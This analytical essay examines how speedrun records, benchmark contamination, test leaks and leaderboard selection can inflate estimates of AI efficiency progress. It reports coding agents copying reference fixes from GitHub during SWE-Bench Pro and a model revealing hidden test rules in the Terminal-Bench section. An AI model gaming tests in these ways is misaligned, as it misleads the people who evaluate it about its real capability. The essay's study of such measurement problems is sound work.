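The records of October 2026 are harder to classify. Brunborg used idle CPUs to build a table of which token (a word or word fragment) most often follows each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The held-out text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Bible that appear one to five times in the text used to build the table. On these passages, the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them,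 although most of the overall gain comes from ordinary phrases.

The table contains only training text, so it doesn't leak the test answers, and lookup could be useful in real systems too. But the race is supposed to measure how quickly a network learns, and the 2024 rules limited the network's size without limiting what it could look up. A network that reaches a loss of 3.28 with hints has probably learned less than one that reaches it without them. This last record accounts for a factor of about 6 in the 400-fold speedup.

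### Tests at larger scale

Jordan acknowledged in the project's notes that some speedrun methods were unlikely to work for larger models. In October 2024, the speedrun program took 12 to 13 minutes where Karpathy's took 45, a speedup of 3.4 to 3.8. Jordan then tested the program on a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, for $233. Karpathy's program had cost $576, so the gain was a factor of 2.5.

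If the two comparisons measured the same thing, the speedup would have shrunk by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 on a model 12 times larger. This factor is only a rough equivalent of a solver's tuning factor, because one comparison used loss and the other a test score. The estimate also predates almost all of the small records since 2025, which are more likely to be specific to the task.

*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reports that the gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger at the smaller size. Its author suspects that some tricks work only at one scale. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain in efficiency, while experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply 2.9-fold. The essay attributes part of the gap to over-optimization for the benchmark. The speedrun only started in 2024, so the 6.8-fold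 figure also assumes that progress was steady over the whole period. Even 1.5 billion parameters is tiny compared with today's leading models, so these tests can't establish how much of the gains would carry over to them.

When races become very short, checking the result can take up most of the measured time. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from databases. The record fell from 41 minutes to about 5, but checking the result took 60 per cent of the remaining time. The model had already passed the target score of 0.816 at the first scheduled check, where it scored 0.871, so a faster check could improve the record but a better training method hardly could. The study also compares its changes over several random seeds and tests transfer by leaving out one database at a time, two controls that a list of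 records lacks.

### AI agents as competitors

The speedrun suits AI agents because they can run an experiment in minutes and get a single number back. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the step from each early record to the next. By February 2026, three AI systems had contributed new records. Hiverge cut the time by 1.3 per cent and Locus by 0.9 per cent. Aster cut it by 1.6 per cent, from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, by using the processors' memory better and avoiding repeated calculations, without changing how the network learns.

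A separate track of the contest fixes the network and counts training steps instead of seconds. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked on this track for two weeks in May, changing only the optimizer, the initial parameters and other settings. They made about 10,000 training runs. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.7, took 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

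Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger trial, with 153 runs by 18 AI models. By then the human record had fallen from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

As with solvers tuned by agents, some of the gain may come from settings that suit only this target, and a lower step count could reflect either those settings or a better optimizer. Running the agents' final recipes unchanged on AlgoPerf's nine tasks would be an easy way to check, since those tasks already have fixed targets and baselines.

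## Could tuning to benchmarks inflate estimates of language-model progress?

A language model's test score can rise without the model becoming more capable if test questions were in its training data or its developers kept whichever version scored best. Efficiency estimates compare how much training computation two models needed to reach the same score, so a model with an inflated score looks more efficient than it is. Results on newly written tests suggest that the inflation is only a few points for many models, but a few points can make an efficiency gain look two or three times as large as it really is.

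### Converting points into computation

Suppose a test score normally rises by 10 points when developers use ten times as much computation. A new model is trained with the same computation as an older one and scores 4 points higher, but only because some of the test questions were in its training data. At the normal rate, gaining 4 points would take 10^(4/10), or about 2.5, times as much computation. The new training method therefore looks about 2.5 times as efficient as the old one, although it is no better.

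In general, let *s* be the number of points that a tenfold increase in computation buys, and *g* the number of unearned points in a model's score. Then

measured gain = true gain × 10^((*g*(new) − *g*(old)) / *s*).

This has the same form as the formula for solver tuning. If both models have 4 unearned points, the error cancels, so the gap biases the rate of progress only if it grows. If the 4 points built up over two years in which efficiency seemed to triple annually, the measured gain is 9-fold but the true gain is 9 / 2.5, or 3.6-fold, which is about 1.9-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

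The number of points gained from extra computation also depends on the starting score. In the capability index of Ho and colleagues, scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50 per cent and flattens towards 100. If the curve has a slope of 1, the value they assign to WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a score of *p* corresponds to a capability of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) above the test's difficulty. Dividing a difference in capability by 0.168, their estimate of the benefit of computation, gives the logarithm of the factor by which computation would have to increase to produce the same difference.

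| Earned score | Score with 4 unearned points | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 84% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 94% | 27 |

On a test with a slope of 2, each factor would shrink to its square root. Either way, a leak inflates estimates most when a test is nearly too easy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in an old test then comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked.

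### New copies of old tests

One way to measure the gap is to write a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible and run the same models on both. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and used the new images to test networks from a decade of research. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that each of four networks labelled correctly.

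| Network | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

By a more lenient measure, which allows five guesses per image, the best network lost about as much accuracy as the field had gained in five years. But the ranking hardly changed, and PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. If years of testing on the same images had inflated the scores, the later networks should have lost more than the early ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the networks scored almost exactly the same as on the original test.

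A network's score on the old ImageNet test images closely predicts its score on the new ones, so a later network that matched AlexNet on the old test would also roughly match it on the new one. This suggests that tuning to the test did little to inflate the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured.

Language models are more exposed, because their training text comes from the internet, where people post test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. To check that the new problems were not harder, they had people solve problems from both sets. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, also did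 about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the originals, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. But correcting for this drop would not have erased their progress. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

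The leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a strong enough model can solve school problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, contamination adds fewer points to scores as models improve, and comparing a weaker contaminated model with a stronger one understates progress.

### What a leak is worth

A test question in the training data does not necessarily raise a model's score. Singh (2026) measured the effect in *LeakScale* with 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. Singh gave one copy of each model extra training on the answers to half of the tasks, and a second copy extra training on the answers to the other half. The models scored 25 per cent on tasks whose answers they had not seen, as expected from guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on the others.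 The size of this effect depends on how strongly Singh applied the extra training, so it does not indicate how much real models gain.

The gain also averaged 6.3 points on both the exact tasks and paraphrases of them, and 4.1 points when the underlying data had a different structure. Many studies look for contamination by rewording the questions and checking whether the score falls, a test that could miss a gain like this one. However, *LeakScale* links each answer to a unique key, and a model that recognizes the key can ignore the wording. Ordinary questions have no such key, so a model should recognize fewer of them after rewording.

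*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models, mostly from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on original and paraphrased questions from four tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Against entirely new questions, the correlation was still 0.972. The method did detect models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. After a correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases, those models scored 19 points better on the original wording.

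A stable ranking helps someone choose a model, but it is weak evidence about the rate of progress. If three successive models cost the same to train, and each gains more points from tuning to the benchmark than the last, their scores will overstate progress even if their ranking doesn't change.

| Model | Earned score | Unearned points | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2025 | 55 | 2 | 57 |
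| 2026 | 60 | 4 | 64 |

The ranking is correct, but the measured gain is 14 points instead of 10. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points, efficiency seems to have risen 25-fold instead of 10-fold. A better check than the ranking is to plot scores on the new test against scores on the old one. In this example, each extra point on the old test would bring only 0.7 points on a clean one. Recht and colleagues found the opposite, with each extra point on the old images bringing 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

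Xiao and Cheng also report how much the gap varied between models, which is more useful for estimating efficiency. The extra advantage on the original wording was zero or less in half of the cases and at most 3.5 points in 95 per cent. If a tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points, an error of 3.5 points corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in computation. The distortion was therefore small for most of these models, though a single comparison could easily be off by a factor of two.

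### Signs that the gap is growing

The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", which means training towards a test without using its questions, from "benchleaking", in which the test questions enter the training data. The researchers gave four base models (models before the later stages of training) a test question and let them keep writing after answering it. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test, word for word, with the correct answers.

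The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 tests, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced questions counted as wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, so contamination can reorder models when it is this uneven. The adjusted score is too low, though, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. On GSM8K, ERNIE reproduced 80 per cent of the questions, and its score fell from 91 to 17 after the adjustment. It answered about 86 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 92 per cent of those it had reproduced. If the remaining questions are a fair measure of its ability,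 the leak raised its score by about 5 points, not 74. Some of them may also have been in the training data without the model reproducing them, so the true effect is somewhere between those two figures.

A comparison between successive versions of one model is more worrying for estimates of progress. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets tasks for AI agents and grades them with tests the agents cannot see. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. When it solved tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and having information about a rule does not always determine whether a model passes. Still, if newer models have more information about the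 hidden tests than older ones, benchmark scores overstate progress.

Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 per cent of 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, but only 68.0 per cent after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. The changes may have made the tasks harder, in which case part of the drop would not be due to contamination. The gap between the two models narrowed by only 2.5 points, from 8.0 to 5.5.

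### Looking up the answers

Coding agents can also raise their scores during the test itself by finding the solution online. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects, whose later versions contain the fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 accounted for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task test. A comparison between a 2023 model that cannot browse the web and a 2026 agent would count these points as progress.

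Flawed tests can also hide progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which one of OpenAI's models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or about 82, had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so the score of a capable model without inside knowledge of the tests would have stopped rising well short of 100 per cent.

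OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible without extra information. These tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about the same as the rise in the best published score over the previous six months (from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent). Older models may have solved some of the same tasks, so we cannot simply subtract the 6.2 points from that rise. All three models OpenAI probed, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

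### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers can raise a score without any leak by testing many versions and publishing the best one. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test private versions there and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

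Part of the benefit of testing several versions of a model and choosing the best is luck. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error on these scores were about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would beat their average by about 20 points, a lead that corresponds to winning 53 per cent of comparisons instead of 50. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer partly selects a better model.

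Training on the website's data made a larger difference. As the share of Arena conversations in a model's final training rose from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and believed the website was treating them unfairly, but the experiment with identical models does not depend on that complaint.

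### Public tests and private tests

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, compares open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 17 tests. It estimates that the open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not accessible.

If the difference of about four months came entirely from tuning to public tests, open models would look about three times as efficient, relative to closed ones, as they really are. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, so four months corresponds to 0.18 units, which is equivalent to multiplying computation by e^(0.18/0.168), or about 3. If the closed models are also tuned to public tests, the tuning common to both cancels out of this comparison.

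The private tests may also measure different skills, and open models may be weaker at these for reasons unrelated to tuning. The newsletter Interconnects assumes that developers of the leading Chinese open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than leading American labs do, and notes that these models are far behind on some unusual tests. But it calls the idea that the models' position comes only from overfitting "incredibly naive and incorrect". The figures fit this view, since an open model that is 8 to 10 months behind on private tests is still far ahead of the best model of two years earlier.

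### How this differs from solvers

A solver tuned to a known instance must still solve it and prove its answer correct, while a language model can repeat an answer from its training data. In principle, its whole score could come from repeated answers, so the possible error in measured progress is much larger than the two- or threefold speedup from tuning a MIP solver.

Test sets in machine learning also stop being useful sooner than those for optimization solvers. MIPLIB has kept the same benchmark set since 2017. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, then dropped it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. Dan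 and colleagues then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, and the best system now solves 99.4 per cent of the remaining 642. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. DeepSWE's 113 tasks were new, which limits contamination, but by November 2026 systems already scored much lower on slightly changed versions.

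Replacing a test removes old leaks, but it can also make errors add up. Suppose model A predates test 1, model B has seen test 1, model C has seen test 2, and each leak adds 4 points to a model's score.

| | Earned score | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 40 | – |
| Model B | 50 | 54 | 50 |
| Model C | 60 | – | 64 |

Suppose test 1 shows a gain of 14 points from model A to model B, and test 2 shows a gain of 14 from B to C. Adding the two gives 28 points when the true gain is 20, an error of 8 points, although no model gains more than 4 points on any test from tuning. If 10 points correspond to a tenfold increase in computation, the 8-point error inflates the estimated efficiency gain 6.3-fold, whereas a 4-point error would inflate it 2.5-fold. Multiplying the speedups of successive solver releases can cause a similar error when the problem library changes from one comparison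 to the next.

The remedy is to run old models on new tests, as Recht and colleagues did with AlexNet. If model A were run on test 2, it would score 40, and the measured gain from A to C would be 24 points. A model can be rerun only while it still exists. Anyone can rerun an open model whose parameters are still online, but only the developer can rerun a closed model that is no longer on sale.

### Which estimates are most exposed

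Estimates based on a single public test are the most vulnerable to inflation, particularly when the test is old and scores are high. One leak of the test can affect the whole result, and developers have a commercial reason to do well on tests they report in their announcements.

Averaging many tests dilutes a leak in any one of them. Ten unearned points on one of 38 equally weighted tests would raise the average by about a quarter of a point. But averaging does not help if a model has seen questions from most of the tests, and errors can accumulate when old tests are linked to new ones. The efficiency estimate is based on the progress that computation does not explain, so the entire error falls on it. In the index of Ho and colleagues, algorithms account for 0.297 units of progress a year, which implies a sixfold efficiency gain. If 0.1 units a year were unearned, which is less than a fifth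 of the total growth in capability, the gain would be e^(0.197/0.168), or 3.2-fold.

Patel and Han used ten tests to measure a 12-fold gain from newer data. Some of that gain could come from leaked test questions if no one removed them from the data first, since a newer text collection has had more time to pick up the questions of a given test.

Loss on general text is the measure least exposed to contamination and tuning, because ordinary passages contain no answers to memorize and a few leaked passages change the result little. Most estimates based on it give an annual gain of 2.0-fold to 2.5-fold. These estimates can still be inflated, because popular books and web pages appear in many copies and developers can choose training text that resembles the test text. They also miss abilities that models acquire after pretraining, so a forecaster who relies on loss to avoid contamination will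 leave out some real progress.

### What this does to forecasts

An error in an annual rate of progress compounds when the rate is extrapolated. Over five years, a 3-fold annual gain multiplies to 243-fold and a 1.9-fold gain to about 25-fold. If the difference between the two rates came from tuning to benchmarks, and that tuning stopped producing gains, the 3-fold forecast would be about ten times too high.

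If test questions keep leaking into training data at the same pace, a forecast of test scores may still be right, because future scores will contain the same error. But it fails as a prediction of what models can do outside the tests, or of how much computation a given ability will require. It also misleads forecasters who ask whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more hardware. A model that scores higher because it has seen the questions is no better at research, so that part of the measured gain cannot help produce the next round of improvements.

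The correction for the leading models is probably moderate. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 2.1-fold annual progress from loss. Unearned points alone would bring the sixfold estimate down to that figure only if they accounted for about 0.17 of the 0.55 units by which capability grows each year, or roughly 4 additional unearned points every year near the middle of a typical test. Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap for the leading models of 2024, so a gap that large would have to be recent. Some 2026 models may have one. But the estimate could be anywhere between 1-fold and 50-fold because it is uncertain how much computation contributes to capability, and that is still a much bigger problem for anyone extrapolating it.
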